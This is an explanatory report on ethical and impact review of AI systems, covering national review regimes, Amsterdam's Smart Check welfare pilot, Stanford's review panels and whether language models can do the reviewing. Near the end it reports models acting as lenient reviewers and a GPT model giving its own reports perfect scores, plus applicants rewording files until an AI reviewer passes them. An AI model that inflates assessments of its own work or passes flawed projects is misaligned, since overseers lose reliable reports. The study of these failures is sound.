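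A tax office that used FRAIA on the childcare score would have had to explain in front of a lawyer why the model included nationality and what it added to fraud detection. That explanation might have been enough to get nationality removed. But the method relies on a participant being willing to object. Even then, FRAIA gives the team no power to stop a project, so a manager who wants the algorithm can record the objection and go ahead.

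### Power, publicity and moral questions compared

| System | Who reviews? | Can they refuse? | Is the result published? | Moral questions beyond the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The organisation's committee or a service centre, with outside experts for listed projects | Yes | No duty to publish | Social value, well-being, balance of risks and benefits |
| EU, Article 27 | The organisation that will use the system | The assessment involves no approval | A summary from public authorities, with exceptions | Few, apart from those that rights already cover |
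| Canada | The department, with expert review from level II | Senior officials or ministers can, at levels III and IV | Yes | Public benefit, alternatives to automation |
| United States | The agency, including a reviewer outside the project | The official who accepts the risk can withhold a signature | Summaries of waivers, but not the assessments | Expected benefits and costs |
| Dutch FRAIA | A mixed team from the public body | No | Not automatically | Public values, necessity, proportionality |

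None of these systems combines a strong power to refuse projects with full public disclosure. Chinese committees can stop a project, but outsiders can't see how often they do or whether their reasons were good. In Canada, the public can read the answers, but projects at levels I and II need no approval.

Every review system also starts with a judgement by the organisation that wants the application. This is partly unavoidable, because that organisation knows its own plans best, but it becomes a problem when the same people decide whether the rules apply at all. To avoid review, the Chinese hospital can call its chatbot a purchase, and the American agency can call its score a minor input. Canada's rules make such arguments harder because they also cover systems that only help with a decision.

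The moral questions are clearest where the law requires an organisation to justify its project instead of describing it. China's well-being heading and FRAIA's proportionality steps both require this justification, whereas a deployer can complete the items in Article 27 without arguing that the system should exist. The EU could fix much of this by using the template to ask which alternatives the organisation rejected and why the people at risk should accept the result.

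Publication may be the most useful feature of a review for a claimant whose correct claim the benefits office has flagged. In Canada, she could read the published answers, see that the office expected few false alarms, and use her own case to challenge that. In China, a committee might have prevented the problem by rejecting the system, but if it approved the system, she would have no right to read its reasons.

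## What has been found where ethical reviews were studied?

Before trying its Smart Check welfare model on real applicants, Amsterdam completed a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRAIA), tested the model for bias, described it in a public register and consulted welfare recipients. The city also gave journalists the code and ran the journalists' tests on its own data, so outsiders can see what each step achieved. Few other reviews have left such a full record, and most studies of them examine only whether people changed their plans.

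### How Amsterdam tried to build a fair model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a real problem in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, because people who are overpaid have to return the money.

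The model calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. Anyone who scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score.

Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up any prejudice in the caseworkers' decisions. More than half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of beneficiaries.

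The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these rates for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
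| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of correct applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

A flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch, but non-Dutch applicants did worse on every other measure. The rates imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. With such different base rates, an imperfect model can't treat both groups equally on every measure. The base rates are uncertain because the labels depended on subjective judgement, as the city admitted.

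The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would affect every group equally. By that measure, the first model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

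To correct the model, engineers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose files had real problems, they gave less weight to the cases of people with a non-Western nationality and more to those of people with a Western one. Among applicants whose files had no problems, they did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

The correction had the side effect of substantially widening the gap between groups in how often a flag was wrong. Lighthouse Reports also found that the first model had been more likely to flag full-time parents whose applications were correct, and that reweighting increased this disparity. The city missed the disparity because it hadn't checked whether applicants had children.

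### Objections from people on welfare

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings. The council's comments led staff to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate.

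The city could have replied that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave applicants in debt. The 3% figure therefore understates how many people a good check might help. But the council was also asking whether the city should profile everyone who applies for welfare, a question that bias testing could not settle. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the project because there was "too much emotion" about the benefit system. He may be right, but that doesn't address the argument about proportionality.

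Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, pointed out that equal rates for migrants and non-migrants could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Because these groups are smaller, the city would also find it harder to detect bias against them.

Elected councillors had little say. They learned about the project in March 2023, the month in which officials planned to start the pilot.

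### What the live pilot found

The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register dates the pilot to April through July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

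The bias had also changed direction. Smart Check now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had wrongly flagged the same groups more often.

The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of the cases it was trained on were worth investigating, and a model trained this way tends to overestimate problems among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

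Some of the reversal could be due to chance. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. Women would then be wrongly flagged 22% more often than men, but a model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, almost one time in five. A longer pilot could have settled the question, and de Koning's team wanted about 12 more months.

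Accounts also differ on whether the city could compare the model directly with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers relies on the caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

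In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a model that showed enormous bias.

### Did Amsterdam's review fail?

De Zwart thinks the city used every tool that experts recommend and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Others can reply that the city tried the model on a limited number of people, measured the results and stopped before it could do more damage. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents the case as an open dispute over whether careful development can make such systems fair, or whether some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights.

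The pilot worked well as an outcome test because the city had decided in advance to check for bias and effectiveness, and an official with the power to stop the project did so when the model failed on both. Many governments learn much less about their systems. Rotterdam, for example, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

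The checks before the pilot were less successful. De Koning saw the corrected model's results as permission to proceed, but those results came from old applications and covered only some groups. Before anyone was investigated, the city could see that the training cases differed from ordinary applicants, and it could have used this to question the threshold.

The critics have the better case on the norm test. Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because of the bias, so an accurate and unbiased Smart Check would probably have been deployed despite the Participation Council's objection. The city never decided whether profiling every applicant was acceptable. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions like this one.

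Stopping the project also returned screening to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the cancellation "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and its own distrust of people on welfare.

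### Stanford's review of research proposals

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which can delay a research grant, starts earlier than Amsterdam's checks did. Researchers describe a project's risks to society, and how they will reduce them, when they apply for funding. In its first year, the panel reviewed six large proposals and 35 small ones. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed and ran the process, report that the panel sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, but eventually supported all 41.

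One team planned a large project to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and the team committed to designing the system for a classroom with a teacher present. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to spy on staff. The researchers first described only how they would protect their own data. After more discussion, they promised that every paper would explain the sensors' privacy features and why those features matter. The panel accepted this, although the promise wouldn't bind a company that copied the sensors and left those features out.

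Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the process had influenced the design of their research. Only six respondents had had their proposals sent back by the panel, and four of them (67%) said the same. All the respondents were willing to go through the process again, though some only if the university required it.

The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change to their project. One of these four was considering a new research question about protecting privacy, with the team's original study of well-being in buildings as one application. Six expected changes later. The other six reported none, including one who had already collected the data that the panel asked about.

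Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of the researchers' attitudes before the review, and that a few people had applied for the grant because it included one. People who like ethical review may therefore be overrepresented. The written record is less open to this bias. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised at least one issue that the researchers hadn't mentioned, most often harm to a particular group. This shows that outsiders notice different risks, but not that those risks were serious or that anyone reduced them.

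Some researchers wanted more help with the hardest part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the harms. One in medicine said the panel never helped the team do this. An engineer who went through several rounds of review called the last one "a little bit like busy work" because the questions weren't going to change the research.

By late 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, representing over $67 million in research funding. Stanford HAI (2024), whose grants depend on the review, drew lessons from these cases in a letter to the US National Science Foundation. Bias was a risk in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and greater inequality in 60%. Because many researchers have no training in ethics, they now get a template with specific questions, such as whose interests a project leaves out. The panel tries to coach them instead of grading their work.

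In one case, researchers wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the template, they realised that someone could use the tool to design poisons. They promised to monitor its use, but the panel asked for stronger measures. The researchers consulted policymakers and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for advice. Their request led the panel to develop a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review influenced more than one project, but the panel's own members chose to describe this case.

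### What researchers change after an ethics flag

People may overstate a review's influence when its organisers ask them about it. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, avoided this problem by comparing documents. They used papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that publishes submissions and reviews even for rejected papers. Its reviewers can tick a box to flag an ethical concern.

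The team found 2,498 flagged submissions among 47,893. Of those flagged, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the team traced 446 of these to a later public version. For each one, they located the reviewer's concern and checked what the authors had done about it.

| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
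| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes to methods and procedures included removing details that identified people, adding safety tests and obtaining consent. But in 83% of cases, the relevant part of the research did not change.

The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Only three of the 25 researchers invited to an interview agreed. One called review "really about an editorial process".

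The 83% figure doesn't mean that researchers ignored that many valid concerns, because some reviewers may have been wrong, and some authors already had suitable safeguards that they only needed to describe better. The study also leaves out projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, which would be the largest effect. On the other hand, authors sometimes change their methods for other reasons, so the flags may not have caused all 76 substantial changes. A comparison with similar unflagged papers would help separate these effects.

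Timing probably explains part of the result. By the time a reviewer sees a paper, the authors have usually collected the data and finished most of the experiments. They can also submit it to another conference, whose reviewers may never learn of the concern. Nishi and colleagues recommend reviewing ethics early and requiring authors to disclose previous flags confidentially. Stanford's panel already reviews projects early and can delay funding, which may be why researchers rate its influence more highly. But the 58% comes from a survey and the 17% counts visible changes in papers, so comparing them would exaggerate the panel's advantage.

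### How Stanford's hospitals assess AI tools

Stanford Health Care requires an assessment of every AI tool proposed for its hospitals and clinics. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the three stages of this assessment. Assessors first ask whether the tool is worth having, then how to install it, and finally how to measure its effects.

In the first stage, hospitals define the problem and look for alternatives to AI. They also estimate the costs and simulate how useful the tool would be with the staff available. A model that correctly identifies 50 patients a day does little good if the nurses have time to call only ten. Before staff start acting on a tool's output, hospitals can run it silently on real patients to check that it works as expected.

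The ethics assessment covers responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoiding harm and patients' autonomy. The team looks especially for points where developers, clinicians and patients want different things. According to Stanford HEAL-AI Lab's *Our Process*, the team interviews eight to ten people about each tool and aims to finish within 30 days. A patient panel and outside experts check the draft report before it goes to the executive committee that makes the decision.

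The first six assessments show how the committee used this information.

| Proposed use | Example of an ethical concern | Decision by early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding narrowed arteries, mostly in the legs | Meant to help patients who are often missed, but would mostly reach white patients | Went ahead |
| Improving hospital records and billing codes | Could raise patients' bills | Went ahead |
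| Measuring calcium in heart arteries on existing scans | Unclear who would act on the results | Did not go ahead, no reason given |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | Might favour patients who already seek care | Too expensive for the number of patients |
| Detecting severe heart attacks in the emergency department | Might reduce other patients' access to heart tests | Too few patients for the cost |
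| Detecting sepsis that starts in hospital | No test in a clinical setting | Would need outside funding |

In the three cases where Callahan and colleagues explain why a tool didn't advance, the reason was cost or scale. The ethics reports may still have mattered, because leaders tended to favour projects whose ethical problems the hospital could monitor or fix by changing how staff used the tool. But these cases don't show that an ethical concern alone would stop an otherwise affordable and useful project.

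The ethics team now says that it sometimes helps the organisation refuse a tool because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits. *Our Process* doesn't say how often. According to Stanford HEAL-AI Lab's *Resources*, the team has also put sample reports online, including one on software that records clinic visits and drafts the notes. Other hospitals can therefore see its reasoning in a few cases.

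Patients have had a regular role since the hospital recruited a panel of 14. According to Stanford HEAL-AI Lab's *Patient Partner Panel*, members receive training and payment, read a plain-English account of a tool and discuss it in groups of four. Among other things, the team asks whether they would prefer more false alarms or more missed cases. An engineer can't answer that from the model's accuracy, because the answer depends on which mistake patients would find worse.

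Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) reports the organisers' view, after a year, that patients gave useful advice "without compromising the timeliness of assessments". Patients who had spent a lot of time in the hospital could point out problems in how staff worked. *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (Mello, Nag and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that involving patients is feasible and valuable. Its four writers run the panel or belong to it, so their judgement is informed but not independent.

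A similar panel might be a cheap way for the hospital with the discharge chatbot to hear from patients who don't use its app. The hospital would have to recruit them outside the app, perhaps through the nurses who answer the phone.

### Weaknesses of research ethics committees

Most universities rely on ordinary research ethics committees, which have older rules and often less support. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) draws on published research, workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and eight expert interviews. It found that committee members are often unpaid volunteers without the time or training to review AI projects properly. They also use principles designed for doctors and patients, which are hard to apply when a researcher has never met the people in a dataset.

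Controversial projects have passed ethical reviews, including image recognition systems that supposedly identify gay people or criminals. Since committees normally judge a project only once, before it starts, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends reviewing high-risk projects again later, for example before publication. It also recommends paying reviewers. Company committees tend to have more resources but are more secretive, and some bind outside experts with strict confidentiality agreements.

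Committees can also apply different standards to the same project. When several institutions run a study together, each may send it to its own committee, which can delay the work and expose disagreements between the committees. Members of a single panel can disagree too. At Stanford, they differed over how aggressively to challenge researchers, and at least one wanted to veto several projects that the panel went on to support. In most of the 25 histories that Nishi and colleagues read, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. The others may have considered it unimportant or may have been concentrating on the mathematics.

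A review's verdict depends partly on luck if another panel would have reached a different one. A university could cheaply measure how often panels agree by sending the same 40 proposals to two separate panels. Bernstein and colleagues expect different members to be similarly concerned about a proposal, but say that a proper study of agreement would help.

### Do reviewed applications cause less harm?

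None of these studies can show whether ethical review reduces harm, because none compares the harm done by reviewed applications with the harm done by similar unreviewed ones. Amsterdam measured how its model treated people, but it is a single case. The Stanford panel study measured opinions and plans, and the conference study measured changes to papers. A team might change its plan without affecting anyone outside the laboratory.

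A good comparison of applications with and without review would need a large sample. If review cut the share of applications that cause serious harm from one in 10 to one in 20, researchers would need about 430 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In 2024, the Stanford hospital team had enough staff to complete about one assessment a month, so reviewing 430 applications would take it more than 35 years. Microsoft, which does 450 sensitive-use reviews a year, could review that many in a year.

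An experiment that left risky applications unreviewed would be hard to justify, but an organisation could give every application its usual review and also send a random selection to a panel of affected people. It would then have to track complaints, errors and injuries for a year or more after deployment. Even if serious harm was too rare to compare, the study could show whether the extra panel led to safer designs or more withdrawals.

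Hospitals could also check the predictions in their old reports. If an ethics team warned that a billing tool might raise patients' costs, the finance department could look at the bills a year later. Enough of these checks would show which warnings tend to come true and which harms reviewers usually miss.

### Cost, delay and false reassurance

Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could instead have hired more people to talk to residents directly. Most of the money presumably went on developing the model, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of a review. The objection is that the city could have saved much of the money by taking the Participation Council's doubts seriously in 2021.

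Review can also save money by stopping a poor project early. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that fitting a single AI model into a hospital's work costs more than $200,000. The strain on reviewers is harder to avoid, because a team that can finish one assessment a month will soon have a queue. The hospital has shortened the process when parts of it were unnecessary. For a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages, it did only the ethics part so that a pilot could begin. Bernstein and colleagues think staff or junior researchers could screen out about half of research proposals before professors read them. This would help, provided someone checks a sample of the screened-out proposals for serious risks.

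Researchers at Stanford mostly accepted the burden of ethical review. Their statement for a small grant was about a page long, and none of the interviewees who were asked wanted it shorter. But the interviewees had all agreed to talk about ethics, and all had won the panel's support.

False reassurance is a more serious drawback, because people may stop looking for problems once a review is over. In the Stanford survey, 73% of researchers thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. That benefits the researchers even if the panel missed something. One researcher asked whether passing the review meant a project was ethically sound, and said an ordinary ethics board would be in real trouble if too many of the studies it approved proved harmful. Bernstein and colleagues accept that their panel will sometimes miss a harm, and suggest that it then publicly acknowledge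 the mistake and consider how to do better.

Amsterdam's register entry could also mislead readers. The city last changed it in September 2025, nearly two years after the cancellation, and correctly lists Smart Check as out of use. But the city still states there that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the old process and selects cases better than staff do. A more careful entry would have included, before the pilot, that the tests used applications from 2021 and 2022, that engineers had corrected only for nationality, and that nobody had checked the results for parents. The city should have added the pilot's findings afterwards.

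## Can AI carry out the review?

A language model could read the hospital team's twelve-page file in seconds, then list harms the team has missed, check the file for gaps, or decide whether the hospital may use the chatbot. Recent tests support using models for the first two tasks if a person checks the results, but they give much less reason to trust a model with the decision.

### Listing possible harms

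Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed an application's benefits and risks and proposed safeguards. Half the teams could use a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For a chatbot companion, three teams with the tool produced 242 ideas, and three without it produced 163. For a system that helps allocate donor kidneys, two teams with the tool produced 138 ideas and two without it produced 98. (The paper's text gives the second increase as 22%, but its own counts make it 41%.)

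Most of the extra ideas were benefits and safeguards. Teams with the tool named 96 risks for the companion and 46 for the kidney system, while teams without it named 80 and 42. Expert raters found the assisted teams' companion risks more plausible and more severe, but no more original. There were so few teams that differences between their members could explain part of the gap.

The tool mostly suggested faults in the model, while people thought more about effects on society and in the long term. Teams that used the tool to review the companion were also more comfortable recommending the companion to a friend than teams that didn't, although the product was the same. A review body should therefore be wary that such a tool may reassure its members even when the product hasn't changed.

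In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) tried to find less obvious risks by having a model play many stakeholders. Their program asks each simulated stakeholder who else the application affects, adds those people, and passes risks between connected stakeholders. It can then prioritise risks raised by stakeholders who link otherwise separate groups. For a chatbot companion, a simulated product manager raised compatibility with existing infrastructure, while a simulated parent raised unhealthy dependence.

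On a five-point scale, this method scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than asking a single model. But 45 AI practitioners had already named 244 risks, and the researchers scored only the generated risks that matched one of them, so the scores can't show whether the simulation finds good risks that practitioners overlook. A reviewer who relied on the models alone would have found only 108 of the practitioners' risks (44%).

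A second experiment gave better evidence that the simulation is useful. Eleven teams of young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, brainstormed from a starting list of risks. The six teams whose list came from the simulation identified more risks than the five whose list came from practitioners, especially risks to society as a whole.

Models can also vary the circumstances. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to write scenarios for 38 health products, with ten variations of each that changed the user, setting and patient. The hospital could generate stories about a teenager, a carer or someone living far from an emergency department. It should still talk to real patients, because simulated patients can't reveal facts about this hospital that nobody has written down.

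Using a model to draft the impact assessment is riskier. Participants who tried the tool in *Privy* (2025) often put its suggestions into their privacy assessments, sometimes unchanged, and some worried that it would bias their thinking or make them think less. Generated text can also be too general. *RiskRAG* (2025) tested a tool that draws on records of real incidents, but found no significant improvement in how well people thought the risks fitted the particular use. A polished file used to be some evidence that a team had thought about its project, but reviewers may now have to question the team in person to know whether it has.

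### Checking a file for gaps

Research ethics committees are an obvious place to try automated checks because many have a backlog. Supporters quoted in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) argue that models could flag errors and omissions, leaving reviewers more time for difficult ethical questions.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* asked three models 32 standard questions about the information sheets in six clinical trial applications. The models checked the sheets against the standards of Britain's Health Research Authority. Two reviewers rated 77.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers "very good", compared with 56.7% for ChatGPT-4o and 45.2% for Microsoft's Copilot. Claude also made up information least often. A committee's results would therefore depend heavily on which model it used.

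In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had two models each extract key facts from Japanese trial documents ten times. GPT-4o reported the trial's aims and background with full accuracy in eight runs, and the older GPT-4 did so in three. Both were right every time about the trial's design and the participants' risks and benefits. One person marked the answers, and nobody compared them with a committee's work.

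The prompt mattered as much as the model. GPT-4o listed two benefits to participants in every run with a tailored prompt, but between three and eight with a standard one. A committee that used the standard prompt to weigh benefits against risks could get a different balance each time.

Finding a statement is easier for AI than judging whether it is adequate. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with people on a reporting checklist for medical studies. Overall agreement was 85.0%. The models agreed completely with the human reviewers on standard formatting, but less on complex questions of method, probably because they relied on surface information.

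At the hospital, a model could easily confirm that the file has a section on human oversight. A good one might also check who is on duty at three in the morning, but it couldn't find out if the file didn't say. The human reviewer found the most serious problems by requesting the business case, the call log and the supplier's contract. A model would need access to those records, or the authority to demand them.

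### Giving the verdict

The models' most encouraging results come from a legal test. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked ten models whether 120 extracts from technical files complied with particular articles of the EU's AI Act. Three legal experts scored each extract from 1 to 5. The researchers measured each model's agreement with the experts' median using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises a four-point disagreement 16 times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

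Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.863 and came within one point of the experts' median on 113 extracts. The experts often disagreed, and their ratings for one extract about credit scoring were 1, 5 and 5. However, another model wrote all the extracts, and each covered one fictional system and a single article, whereas real files are longer and messier.

Some models were too lenient, which is a serious fault in a reviewer whose job includes refusing projects. OpenAI's o3-mini gave a higher score than the experts' median on 54.2% of the extracts and a lower one on only 1.7%. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but worsened its results on the other measures. Similarly, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that when GPT-4o marked legal exam answers written by models, it gave higher marks than the human examiners and overlooked many of the legal and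 logical weaknesses they had found.

In compliance tests, models at least have a legal text to apply. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models' judgement without such a text by asking them which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals with confident scores at least two points apart. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a smaller test, in which GPT-5.5 and human experts compared AI-generated research reports.

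| Test | Model | Agreement with experts | Experts' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marino and colleagues, 120 extracts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 (weighted kappa) | 0.651 (Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure) |
| Baig and colleagues, 92 pairs | Anthropic's Fable 5 | 60% | 77% (estimated) |
| *The Alien Space of Science*, 10 pairs | GPT-5.5 | Matched the majority on 8 of 10 | 58% |

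Fable 5, the best model tested, did little better than chance on the 92 pairs. Guessing would get about 50%, and each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure is high partly because the test left out unclear cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. GPT-5.5's better result is also weak evidence, because someone guessing would match the majority on at least eight of ten pairs about once in 18 attempts.

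A model's skill at judging research proposals is only a rough guide to how well it would carry out ethical review. Researchers choose the more promising of two projects, while a review body may have to refuse both. There were also no affected people to consult about the proposals. Above all, agreement with experts doesn't make a verdict right, since a model that always agreed with the staff who approved Meta's chatbot rules would have approved those rules too.

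### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta decided to automate much of its review process before most of these results existed. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported on internal documents that described plans to automate up to 90% of risk assessments for products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it could go to billions of users.

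Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. People can still review a project, for instance if it involves new risks, but the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

Meta said it wanted to simplify decisions and would automate only "low-risk decisions", keep human experts for "novel and complex issues" and audit the automated decisions. It also said it had invested more than $8 billion in privacy, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec*. However, the internal documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Its European headquarters in Ireland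 would keep responsibility for decisions about users in the EU.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Another former executive warned that launching more products with less scrutiny would increase the risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade at Facebook, was more favourable and thought AI could reduce duplicated work, as long as people checked its output.

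Krieger's objection would still apply even if the AI were excellent. If a team wrongly reported that its product won't reach children, the AI's decision would suit the product the team described but not the actual one. Meta could fix this by having someone outside the product team check the answers and choose which projects people review.

That August, the public learned that Meta's chatbot rules, which human staff had approved, allowed romantic chats with children. Defenders of automation can fairly say that human review is no guarantee either. But *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, by the privacy group EPIC, argues that AI can't overcome flawed company policies. An automated reviewer that faithfully applied Meta's rules would have accepted such chats every time.

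### Volume, speed and consistency

The strongest argument for automation is that people can't review every application. Microsoft put nearly 2,500 products and features through its generative AI review process in a year, while Stanford's hospital team could complete about one full assessment a month. If the alternative is no review, even a mediocre model could prevent some harm.

Suppose a company has 2,000 projects a year, and 100 of them would cause serious harm. A model flags 90 of those, along with 190 of the 1,900 harmless ones. People then read 280 files instead of 2,000, but the 1,720 projects that the model clears include ten harmful ones.

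An audit could easily miss the ten harmful projects that were cleared. If auditors checked 100 of the cleared projects at random, they would have a 55% chance of finding none of the ten, even if they recognised every harmful project they saw. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to check about 450. A company that promises to audit automated decisions should therefore say how many it checks and how it picks them.

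Consistency is a weaker argument for AI review than it seems. *EthicAlly* (2025), which presents a prototype adviser on research ethics, warns that a model may interpret the same proposal slightly differently each time. Reviewers can run the check several times and look into any disagreement. Models could also help make human decisions more consistent. A researcher interviewed in Spirit of Science Policy's *Chat-IRB?* suggests that a model could prompt a board to reconsider or justify a decision that departs from the board's precedents. The board would still decide, and might have a good reason for the difference.

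### What better models would not fix

Better models would probably miss fewer gaps, invent less and be less lenient. They would help less with blind spots that the reviewing model shares with the application. If the hospital's chatbot doesn't recognise "my calf feels a bit tight" as a possible sign of a blood clot, a reviewer built on the same model may find nothing wrong with the conversation. Upgrading both wouldn't make their remaining mistakes independent.

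*Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025) describes a GPT model that overrated its own work. The model gave its own reports an average score of 100% and those by Meta's LLaMA 93%, while human experts gave them 62% and 64% respectively. The experts preferred the GPT reports in most direct comparisons, so it was reasonable to rank them first, but not to give them a perfect score. A model from another company may catch more problems, though models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes. The hospital would also need clinicians to check some of the conversations that the model had passed.

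Applicants can also exploit an AI reviewer if they can consult it without limit. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documents to get a favourable assessment. A team with access to the reviewing model could keep rewording its documents until they passed, without changing the product. A better model would be harder to fool, but the review body should also limit attempts and keep every version submitted.

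Uniform moral judgement is a problem even if the model makes no factual mistakes. Reasonable people disagree about whether helping 900 patients justifies making 100 worse off. If every hospital used the same model, its answer would become the rule everywhere without a public decision to adopt it. Separate committees can be arbitrary, but when one refuses a project that another accepts, people can compare the reasons and the results. Developers could build models that present several moral views, but someone would still have to choose between them.

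A court can still hold the hospital liable when a model gives the verdict. But the project team can blame the model, the model's supplier can blame the file, and the manager can say that the process was followed. Naming one person to sign each verdict helps only if that person has time to examine it. Someone who signed 2,500 a year would have to examine about ten every working day.

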